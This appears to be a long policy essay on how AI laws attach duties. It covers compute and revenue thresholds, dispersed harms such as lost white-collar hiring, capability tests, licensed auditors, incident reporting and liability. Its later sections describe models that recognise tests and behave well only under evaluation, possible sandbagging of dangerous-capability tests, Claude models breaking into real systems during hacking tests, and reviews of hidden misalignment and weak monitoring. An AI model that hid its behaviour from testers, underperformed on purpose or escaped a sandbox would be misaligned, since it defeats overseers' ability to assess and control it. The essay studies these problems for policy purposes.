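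The result also holds when the firms split revenue unevenly. In the simple game, some weak floor on the downstream firm backfires under any fixed split that gives both firms something. Laufer and colleagues also let the firms negotiate the split after hearing the rule, and a floor of 0.49 still lowered safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

The full version, in which firms also invest in performance, has the further condition that improving either safety or performance must not make the other too much more expensive. Otherwise the firms might invest only in performance, leaving no safety for a floor to reduce. Under that condition, Laufer and colleagues prove that there is always some weak floor on the downstream firm that backfires. To prove that both firms can gain from a pair of floors, they also assume that investing in safety doesn't make performance very much cheaper. A floor on the upstream developer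 alone never backfires in their model, but a pair of floors can if both are weak and most of the burden falls downstream.

The model is theoretical. It contains no data from AI companies, and its numbers have no real units. Laufer also writes in Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. He wrote the article for general readers after the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study.

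Some of the model's assumptions are also doubtful. It treats a unit of safety as the same whoever provides it, but Laufer notes that a downstream firm can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the base AI model. If the firm can't repair them either, an upstream developer that cuts back on safety could do more damage than the model predicts. Competition might reduce the damage, because the developer could lose customers to a rival. The theorems cover one upstream developer and one downstream firm, and Laufer and colleagues leave competition for later work.

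The laws also differ from the model. The EU places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models and, from December 2027, on makers of high-risk systems, so its rules don't apply only to downstream firms. Colorado puts most of its duties on the company that makes a decision about someone, but these mainly concern notices, explanations and human review. A duty to explain a rejected loan, for example, sets no minimum level of safety, so it gives the upstream developer much less of a guarantee than the model's safety floor does.

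### Have AI developers avoided the compute thresholds?

AI companies and researchers expected compute thresholds to affect developers' behavior. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the AI company Cohere, warns that developers might game a threshold instead of dealing with risks. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts how many models will exceed the American and European thresholds, notes that the rules could make releasing such models less attractive, in which case its forecast would be too high. Legal scholars have also identified loopholes in how current rules count compute and proposed ways to close them. None of this shows that any developer has kept a model below a threshold to escape the duties.

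Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, but it probably didn't keep them below the threshold to avoid the law. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and a company trying to avoid the law would have little reason to ask for a threshold ten times lower, as Anthropic did. Its largest models probably make it a frontier developer anyway, so keeping a smaller model below the threshold avoids only the duties attached to that model. The incentive to stay below is stronger for a developer whose largest model is close to the threshold, because one more model could bring the whole company under the law.

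There are reasons to expect less bunching among AI developers than among French firms. A French firm grows by a few employees at a time and loses little by stopping at 49. Developers often increase compute several times over between model generations, so few planned training runs are likely to fall just above a threshold. Companies have even less reason to stay under the revenue threshold. A company that could grow from $400 million to $800 million a year would have to turn away $300 million in sales to stay at $500 million. If a safety framework and its staff cost $5 million a year, few companies would give up those sales to avoid the expense.

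A company can also accept that it has crossed a line but dispute what it must do as a result. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, and it defended itself by pointing to the framework's wording. The trigger was a capability level that OpenAI had chosen, so the case isn't evidence about compute thresholds. It is relevant to the state laws, because they require large developers to follow frameworks that the developers write.

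### What data would show avoidance

Cost-cutting and avoidance should leave different patterns in the data. Better methods reduce compute for models of every size, so they shift the whole distribution downward. Avoidance moves models from just above a threshold to just below it. Europe's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the American states use 10^26. If models clustered just below both thresholds but not at other values, the pattern would be hard to explain by cost-cutting alone. The evidence of avoidance would be stronger if a legislature changed its threshold and the cluster moved with it.

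It would also help to compare developers that have more to gain from staying below the line with those that have less. If developers with no frontier model clustered just below 10^26 FLOP and developers that already had one did not, a general wish to save money would not explain the difference, because both groups pay for compute.

The small number of models is a serious limitation. If ten models are close to the threshold and each is equally likely to fall on either side, eight or more will fall below it by chance about one time in 18. With 100 such models, 80 or more would fall below it less than once in a million times. Garicano and colleagues had a whole country's firms to study, whereas Epoch AI expected only about 30 models to exceed the American threshold by 2027.

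Researchers would also need much better measurements. Nesov's two figures for the first training run of the Opus 4 models differ by a factor of four. With errors of that size in either direction, estimates for a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP could range from about 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26, and researchers couldn't detect a cluster of models just below the threshold. Developers would also have to count the same operations in the same way. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) covers this problem.

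Testing whether companies avoid the line requires figures for models just below it as well as above it, but the laws mostly collect information about models above it. Developers have to notify the European Commission about models above 10^25 FLOP, for example. The technical documentation that Europe requires for smaller general-purpose models could supply some of the missing figures. In the United States, cloud companies have records of how much computation their customers used, but developers that own their chips would have to provide their own records.

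Finding fewer models above a threshold than *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts is weaker evidence that developers are avoiding it, because they may instead have run short of chips or found methods that need less compute. Releasing a model everywhere except the EU is a clearer sign that rules affect a company's decisions, although the reason might be privacy or copyright law rather than AI law.

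Internal records could show, without statistics, whether a developer shrank a particular training run to stay under a legal threshold. If the developer planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, cut it to 9 × 10^25 after legal advice, and left the reserved chips idle while the model was still improving, saving money would be a poor explanation for the cut. An auditor with access to training plans, or a court that ordered the developer to produce them, could check for this.

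## Which effects have no single model, company or use behind them?

Some effects of AI add up from many separate decisions, with no single model, company or use behind them. This is dispersion, one of the four possible sources of a lasting mismatch. Suppose that 300,000 companies each leave one vacancy unfilled every year because software now does the work. After five years there are 1.5 million fewer jobs, although no company has dismissed anyone, broken a law or used a dangerous model. An inspector who visited any one of these companies would find five missing jobs and nothing to object to, whereas an auditor can look for the people who decided to shrink a training run to escape a law.

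### Misuse, accidents and structure

In 2019 most discussions of AI risk distinguished misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, from accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added structural risk, which comes from the way a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives. Its example is the European railroads before the First World War. Nobody misused the trains, and they worked as intended, but their timetables were so interlocked that governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped turn a crisis into a vast war, though historians still debate how much it mattered.

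Changing one person's or company's behavior leaves a structural risk about the same. Misuse, by contrast, becomes less likely if someone stops the malicious user, and accidents become less likely if the engineer is more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, associates the word "structural" with cases where no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Such cases are hard to cover by law, because a law has to place its duties on someone.

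The categories overlap, however. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian whom it had detected early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad. The new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting their unit at the time. Competitive pressure contributed to the death, but a law could still have required Uber to leave the brakes on. Such a rule fails against structural causes only when no single company's conduct makes much difference to the result. The displacement of workers, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe list among the structural effects of AI, comes much closer to meeting that condition than the crash does.

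### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, who can bargain or quit, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over more of these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after the people they no longer needed.

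People would still have votes and money to spend, but many of them get that money from wages. Companies that earned large profits without workers could also use their wealth to influence politics, so people who lost influence over the economy would find it harder to keep influence over the state. Each step could make sense to whoever took it, because a company that didn't use cheap AI labor might lose customers to one that did. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way without any AI system seizing power.

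The main objection is that people would notice and respond. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, users could ask them for warnings and for help protecting their interests. Voters could tax the owners of AI while they still had the power. Retired people don't work, yet politicians court them. Supporters of the argument can answer that retired people vote in countries that still depend on other people's work and taxes, and that an AI system that faithfully serves a company will help it compete.

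Another objection is that the theory is hard to disprove, since it predicts a slow change without specifying how much influence people should have lost by a given date. It describes where present trends might lead, and most working-age adults still earn wages. Employment is the part of the argument that researchers can already measure, though not very well.

### The missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US compared American white-collar employment with its trend from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that there were about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if that trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

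The size of a gap like this depends heavily on the trend line. If underlying growth had been 0.2 percentage points a year lower after 2019, the expected total would be about 460,000 jobs lower after seven years. That would reduce the gap to about a million, even if AI had no effect. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

Their figures on job advertisements point more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while it barely changed across the broader economy. But those industries may differ from others in ways unrelated to AI.

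RAISE US also has unusual backers for a group that studies this question, including Anthropic, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation (Chalfant, *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*). However, SAN's *Can Big Tech’s biggest AI disruptors ease the disruption?* reports that only philanthropic organizations fund the group's research arm.

Goldman Sachs instead counted the layoffs that American companies announced and attributed to AI, which totaled 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) explains that the count doesn't confirm that every announced layoff took place, and that it leaves out hiring freezes and departing employees who weren't replaced. It therefore misses most of what the Burning Glass researchers describe, because people who were never hired don't appear in layoff counts. Goldman Sachs also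 estimates that data center construction has added 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022, but the two figures cover different periods, so the difference between them isn't AI's net effect on jobs.

The layoff count also relies on the reasons companies choose to give. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that keeps a similar count, recorded 38,579 job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can move a monthly total, but AI's real effect on work is unlikely to have fallen by 97 percent and then mostly recovered. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, which Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) calls "AI-washing". Others may describe a cut that AI made possible as ordinary restructuring.

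Economists can try to estimate the effect without asking companies for their reasons. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports the bank's estimate from earlier in the year that AI reduces monthly job growth by about 25,000 where it replaces workers and adds about 9,000 where it helps them, a net loss of 16,000 jobs a month. At that rate, the loss over the 42 months of the layoff count would be about 670,000 jobs, more than three times the announced layoffs but less than half of the white-collar gap. The true total is probably lower because far fewer companies used AI in 2023.

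### Evidence from employers

Employers' answers suggest a smaller effect. In 2026 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Among companies that use AI, 11 percent had cut staff in the past year and 39 percent had added staff, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Among companies that don't use AI, 12 percent had cut staff. Of the AI-using companies that cut staff, 9 percent called AI a major reason and another 24 percent called it a minor one. So about 3.6 percent of companies using AI (0.11 × 0.33) had cut staff at least partly because of AI.

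The similar rates of 11 and 12 percent don't prove that AI has no effect. Companies that adopt AI may have been growing already. A company without AI may also cut staff because it has lost customers to a competitor that uses AI. The survey would correctly count those job losses under companies that don't use AI, which would make AI's effect look smaller.

Employers that reduce staff because of AI often do so by freezing hiring. Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям* reports that 38 percent of them only froze hiring, 28 percent only laid people off and 31 percent did both. Nearly half of the employers that gave AI some role in their cuts told the OECD that inexperienced workers suffered more, while 9 percent reported the opposite. But Journal du Net's *L'OCDE affirme que l'IA ne provoque pas de "baisse généralisée" de l'emploi* (2026) reports that the OECD found young people's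 difficulties entering the labor market began before the rise of generative AI.

Anthropic's economists heard a similar account when they interviewed people at 58 American companies. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that only two companies had eliminated a role and let someone go as a result, but about two thirds had hired fewer people than they would have without AI. Ten had hired more people because of it. All 58 were Anthropic customers and the sample was not random, as Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) points out, so the interviews can't support a national estimate, but they illustrate how hiring can slow without layoffs.

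Nine of the companies had also cut contractors. One financial company had dropped well over a hundred data processors and developers abroad, whose lost work would not appear in American employment figures.

AI could therefore account for a small or large part of the white-collar gap. Its current share is also weak evidence of its future effects. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Harvard Gazette that AI's effects on the labor market so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five to fifteen years.

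### Why moving a threshold would not help

If California lowered its compute threshold to cover every model in ordinary office software, more developers would publish transparency reports, and the large ones would assess whether their models could help kill more than 50 people. Neither requirement would affect whether an accounting firm hires another bookkeeper. A ban on training models above some threshold might preserve jobs, but it would leave existing models in use and could only work by withholding new AI from everyone, including companies that would hire more people because of it.

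A revenue threshold is more loosely connected to employment, because a developer earns more as other companies use its models more. But the duty falls on the developer, while its customers decide how many people to employ. Two customers might pay the same amount for a programming assistant, and one might then hire two fewer programmers while the other hires two more to build products it couldn't afford before.

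The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software for hiring and managing staff, but the hiring part doesn't apply if a company uses AI to do the work and never advertises a job. Legislators could add "replacing workers" to the list, but an employer would then have to work out whom it would have hired without AI. The new entry could also cover much older software, such as spreadsheets, that does work people once did.

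The Act's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes harm to society as a whole, so someone could argue that it covers mass unemployment. Even then, each provider would have to reduce the risk only from its own model. If ten providers had similar models and one withdrew, its customers could move to the other nine. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, mass unemployment would have no single company behind it, because changing one company's behavior would leave employment almost unchanged.

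### When everyone uses the same model

Dispersed harm can also arise in individual decisions about people. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants who would have repaid a loan, and a million such applicants try all five. If the lenders' errors are unrelated, about ten applicants will be rejected everywhere (0.1^5 of the million). If all five lenders use the same model and it makes the same decision each time, 100,000 will be rejected everywhere. Each lender's error rate is 10 percent in both cases, so an audit of any one lender would not detect the difference.

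Researchers call this reliance on a shared system algorithmic monoculture. They call its effect outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people get the same bad result everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that a shared algorithm can make a group of employers choose worse candidates overall, even if it is more accurate than the method each employer would otherwise use. Each employer has a good reason to adopt the algorithm, but when all of them do, they lose the benefit of independent judgments.

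Using different models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. In one test dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design tended to make similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

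The study used test questions rather than real loan applications, so it doesn't show how many people employers or lenders have shut out. It does suggest that if lenders each switched to the best available model, their decisions would become more alike, even if they bought their models from different companies.

Existing triggers work better here than with employment. Credit scoring and recruitment are both on the AI Act's list. But the duties apply to each system separately, and all five lenders in the example could meet them. Legislators could add a trigger based on how many lenders use the same system, a number its maker would know. That would catch a shared model but not five different models that make the same mistakes. To find those, a regulator would have to compare decisions across lenders.

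### Laws that were meant for these effects

Defenders of thresholds can reply that nobody designed them for these effects. Heim and Koessler proposed compute as a filter for dangerous models, and the state laws are aimed at catastrophes. A drop in office hiring doesn't mean that a law aimed at cyberattacks has failed. Legislatures have long had tax, labor and competition law, much of which works without tracing an effect to its cause.

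American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages, which comes to $4,590 on a $60,000 salary. They pay no payroll tax on a software subscription at the same price. A legislature that wanted more hiring could cut this tax for every employer without finding out which job openings had disappeared because of AI. Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs whether the cause was a model, a foreign competitor or a recession. Competition authorities can try to block a merger that would leave most lenders with a single supplier of credit scores.

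These laws also have triggers, and a hiring slowdown doesn't set off some of them. California's WARN Act, which requires advance notice of mass layoffs, generally applies when an employer with at least 75 workers lays off 50 or more within 30 days. It doesn't help a graduate who can't find a first job. That graduate usually can't claim unemployment insurance either, because eligibility depends on past earnings.

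Laws that require proof of a cause can be hard to use. The Harvard Gazette cites estimates that the United States lost 1.5 to 2 million jobs between 2000 and 2007 because of the surge in Chinese imports. Congress had a program for such workers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, but officials first had to find that foreign trade had contributed importantly to their job losses. A similar program for AI would need evidence of cause that economists lack.

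California has tried starting from an outcome, AI's effects on employment. Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-6-26* on 21 May 2026, and it contains no compute threshold, revenue threshold or list of AI uses. Newsom gave state agencies 90 days to review research on AI and jobs, including possible early warning signs, and to launch a public dashboard of AI's effects on employment by sector. The agencies had 180 days to recommend changes to the WARN Act and to review severance pay and other support for displaced workers. Newsom also asked for options that would direct part of AI companies' revenue toward uses of AI that benefit the public.

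According to DLA Piper's *California Governor issues Executive Order on AI workforce disruption* (2026), the order imposes no direct obligations on businesses, though it may lead to rules requiring earlier notice of AI-driven layoffs. The order could avoid thresholds partly because it imposes no such obligations, but a notice rule would have to specify which layoffs trigger it. If it applied only to layoffs caused by AI, employers would have to identify the cause themselves and would have a reason to name a different one. A rule for all large layoffs would avoid that problem but would still miss people who were never hired.

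Causation is also a problem for the dashboard. Newsom told the agency to use unemployment insurance data. Benefit claims come mostly from people who lost a job, but employers also file payroll records with the same system, and these can reveal slower hiring in a sector. They can't show whether AI or interest rates slowed it. A state can still use the data to decide where to offer training or income support, because people who are out of work need help whatever the cause.

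The defenders rebut a broad version of the structural thesis but concede a narrower one. The 1.5 million missing jobs can't count against California's SB 53, because legislators never intended it as an employment law. But the defenders also accept that redrafting a trigger based on models, developers or listed uses would not make it suitable for protecting employment, as the structural thesis predicts for dispersed effects. This concession does little to weaken their position if legislators use other laws for those effects. Newsom signed the workforce order about eight months after SB 53, so he apparently didn't expect SB 53 to address them.

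## Can rules attach closer to outcomes, and when is a poor fit good enough?

Tax and labor law may be suited to dealing with a hiring slowdown, but frontier AI laws exist to prevent catastrophes. If compute and revenue are too loosely connected to catastrophes, legislators can attach duties to something closer to the harm. But evidence of harm arrives late and is harder to establish than a count of computing operations. Suppose a company starts training a model in January, tests it in July and releases it in September. In November a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and several patients die.

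| A duty could depend on | Earliest date | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | January | How many operations the run will take |
| Capability | July | That the model can carry out such an attack |
| An auditor's judgment of risk | July | That people would misuse the model and its safeguards would fail |
| An incident | November | That the model took part in the attack |
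| Liability | Perhaps years later | That the developer's conduct caused the deaths |

The hospital's own defenses don't fit this pattern. The hospital can improve them at any time, without knowing which model a criminal will choose.

### Updating and combining thresholds

The smallest change is to keep a threshold but make it easier to revise. California's yearly review of SB 53 can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. If training efficiency triples every year, a threshold that takes 18 months to revise will be about five times too high by the time it changes (3^1.5), compared with about 1.3 times for one that takes three months (3^0.25).

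An agency could probably change the threshold within three months if it had the power. But the threshold determines which companies face duties and fines, so an official who lowered it tenfold would bring many companies under the law without a legislative vote. The legislature could limit this power, for example by letting the agency choose any threshold between 10^25 and 10^26 and making each change lapse after a year unless legislators confirm it.

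Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested. They want regulators to be able to change both the metric a threshold uses and its value. That would help if compute stopped being informative altogether, but developers planning a training run a year ahead need to know what regulators will measure.

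They also favor combining measures, with compute as the first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed. Regulators then look at evaluations of a model's risks and at its downstream reach, such as its number of users. The filter saves money. If developers release 1,000 models a year and a thorough test costs $200,000, testing every model costs $200 million, while testing only the 40 above a compute threshold costs $8 million. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in 2024 that requiring tests of every model would ruin many startups, and that most of the models tested would be obviously harmless.

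But if the filter passes only 80 percent of dangerous models on to testing and the tests detect 90 percent of those, the system finds 72 percent of all dangerous models (0.8 × 0.9). Better tests reduce false alarms but can't raise that share above 80 percent.

Reach could instead trigger duties on its own, so that a companion chatbot with 20 million users would have them regardless of its training compute. This suits harms that grow with use. It's a poor fit for a model that could help someone make a weapon the day it's released because, as Transformer objected, nobody can count users before release. Regulators would also need a way to count users. A company knows how many people log in to its own service, but downloads of an open-weight model don't show how many people use it.

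### Testing what a model can do

A capability trigger avoids most of the difficulties of counting compute. A tester chooses a dangerous task, such as breaking into a protected network, gives the model suitable tools, removes the safeguards that would make it refuse, and records how often it succeeds. Duties apply if the success rate passes a set level, whether the model got its ability from a huge training run, a better algorithm or a teacher model.

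Companies already use such triggers in their own policies. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal evaluations put the model past the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI couldn't have used a compute or revenue threshold to decide when to pause. But OpenAI set the cybersecurity threshold, ran the tests and decided how to respond, and a law would have to give at least some of those jobs to someone else.

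A test score is itself a proxy for what a model will do when other people use it. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 1 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. A tester who runs it 100 times has a 63 percent chance of seeing a success (1 − 0.99^100), while a criminal who runs it 1,000 times is almost certain to get one. Tests can also measure something other than what their designers intended. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study which found that many tests meant to show whether models are harmless mostly reflect general capability.

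Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which makes good behavior in a test less informative. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Suppose a model breaks its instructions on 5 percent of real tasks, but detects 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in them. Testers will measure a failure rate of 1 percent. If its successor is just as unreliable on real tasks but detects 96 percent of tests, they will measure 0.2 percent and may conclude that it is five times safer. Capability scores could be misleading in the same way if a model deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous skills.

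Testing can itself be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The models were also running without the safeguards of the released versions. A law that required more tests of this kind would need rules for running them safely.

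Even with good tests, people may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy treats the automation of AI research as a dangerous capability because it could make AI progress much faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and thought Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

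METR's estimate of a twofold speedup reportedly has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a law set its threshold at a doubling, a company and its regulator could use the same evidence to defend different answers about whether the threshold had been crossed. Replacing a compute threshold with a capability threshold would therefore bring back many of the doubtful cases that counting operations avoids. Anthropic also revised its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons between its last two risk reports. Such revisions may be sensible as knowledge improves, but the freedom to make them also lets a company loosen its own thresholds.

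### Licensed auditors and regulatory markets

Legislators can also ask an outsider to judge whether a company's models are safe enough. California's proposals of November 2026, which followed the Hugging Face attack, go much further than the Illinois compliance audit. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed auditors called independent verification organizations would turn them into test procedures. According to UA.News, these auditors would assess models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings.

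The proposals would also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI and require developers to disclose how much computation they use to automate their research. None of this is law yet. CalMatters reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

Lawmakers still have to decide which companies need an auditor. The California governor's press release describes standards that all AI companies must follow, while UA.News refers to major developers. If the legislature chooses major developers, it will have to define "major", and compute and revenue are the obvious measures.

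Two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 prepare for such a system without requiring any company to use it. SB 813 lets auditors apply to become independent verification organizations. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone who hasn't registered with the state from selling AI compliance audits. An auditor may not review its own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the client within the past 12 months. According to Mondaq, if someone sues a company over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The audit could therefore become a new proxy for whether the company was careful.

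The law professor Gillian Hadfield, one of four experts who advised on California's proposals, has long argued for a larger role for private regulators. In 2023 she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets, in which the government would decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would withdraw the license of any regulator that failed to deliver the outcome. Regulators could change their methods without waiting for a new law.

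This comes close to regulating outcomes directly, but it requires the government to be able to observe them. The government could compare two regulators of self-driving cars by their clients' crash rates, but catastrophes are too rare for that kind of comparison. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 0.1 percent chance. The first group has about a 90 percent chance of a clean record after ten years, and the second about 99 percent. The records will usually look the same even though one group is ten times as dangerous, so the government would have to judge the regulators by their staff and procedures.

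Competition can also reward the least demanding regulator. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them. The state's experts suggest that officials might assign auditors to companies instead. Auditors also need expensive resources from the companies they examine. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. The investigation also relied on a model from the same family as one of the attackers.

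### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work shows how hard the auditor's job is. Anthropic argues at length in its August 2026 report that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. It claims, among other things, that pervasive, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its precautions would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

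A reviewer has to check the chance of such misalignment as well as how often precautions fail. In a hypothetical case where precautions fail 40 percent of the time, a 2 percent chance of misalignment gives a 0.8 percent chance of catastrophe, while a 10 percent chance gives 4 percent. A reviewer who can't tell whether the chance of misalignment is 2 or 10 percent can't tell which of those risks is correct, however carefully the company has measured its precautions.

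In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they called its report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Although they were judging risk directly, they agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training.

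They had also read examples left out of the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If a law only required companies to publish their risk assessments, everyone else would see only the more favorable evidence.

The October review was quick and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had far more data for its November study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain how to put it together. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping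 competitors. California's plan for unredacted findings would let regulators see such evidence, but they would still have to interpret it.

METR (2026) considers it much more promising to assess a whole company periodically than to test one model when it goes on sale, since a model can do damage inside the company before then. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies, though it doesn't make each assessment easy.

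### Reporting incidents

An incident report describes something that has already happened, so nobody has to predict it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend reporting systems because even well-designed safety rules will miss some harms. They add that existing agencies may be able to act on the reports without new powers over AI. For example, a health regulator could respond to a pattern of bad medical advice.

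Besides wider reporting, California's experts want to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. A shorter deadline helps only after a company has noticed the incident. Anthropic found its first three break-ins in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity. It missed a fourth, from January, and found it only in August while preparing files for METR. The new deadline would save 13 days, but the fourth break-in went unnoticed for seven months.

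Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other case as serious. Other companies may search less thoroughly, and their lawyers may prefer that. Casper and colleagues quote common legal advice against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Whistleblowers can partly make up for this, and California's experts propose to protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff.

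California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. This confidentiality may make companies more candid, but researchers and competing developers can learn less from the failures reported.

### Liability after harm

Liability attaches to the outcome, because a court orders a company to pay for damage it has caused. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law and AI, points out that the threat of paying also gives companies a reason to be careful before any harm occurs. Legislatures don't have to guess which models will be dangerous, and companies can weigh their own risks using information that regulators lack.

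Liability gives a company less reason to prevent harm when victims are unlikely to win or the company couldn't pay them in full. Suppose a safety measure costs $30 million and removes a 1 percent chance of $10 billion in damage. The measure is worthwhile because it prevents $100 million in expected damage. If victims could always prove the cause and collect, the company would save $100 million in expected payments and would adopt it. If they could prove the cause only a quarter of the time, the company would save $25 million and might not adopt it. The same is true if victims could always prove their case but the company had only $2 billion to pay them, because the measure would then save it only $20 million. Liability therefore works worst for the catastrophes that frontier laws address, where the damage may exceed what a developer could pay.

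Liability is also slow, and LawAI argues that it tends to undercompensate people who can't afford lawyers and groups whose members each lose too little to justify a lawsuit. Developers pay the initial cost of rules that apply in advance and usually pass it on to customers, whereas under liability the victims bear the loss until a court decides otherwise.

Courts also need proxies for careless conduct. Casper and colleagues suggest letting judges compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers, which would reward the most careful companies. But thorough documentation doesn't guarantee a safe model, and a court that relied heavily on such comparisons would encourage companies to improve their paperwork.

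### Protecting what people attack

Better defenses can reduce damage even from attackers unaffected by any duty on developers, and this approach doesn't require anyone to prove afterward which model caused which harm.

Developers can help by giving defenders new models first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply to a critic that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June. Until then, only selected partners could use them, to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. In the reply, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that many companies secured their software in time, and that Anthropic probably lost much of its several-month lead because of the delay.

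Suppose a partner uses the model to fix a fifth of its remaining weaknesses every month. After four months, 41 percent are left (0.8^4). A hospital that wasn't a partner still has all of its weaknesses when attackers get the model in June. So early access depends on another selection rule, the one for choosing partners. If a developer chooses them for their size or importance, small organizations will often miss out.

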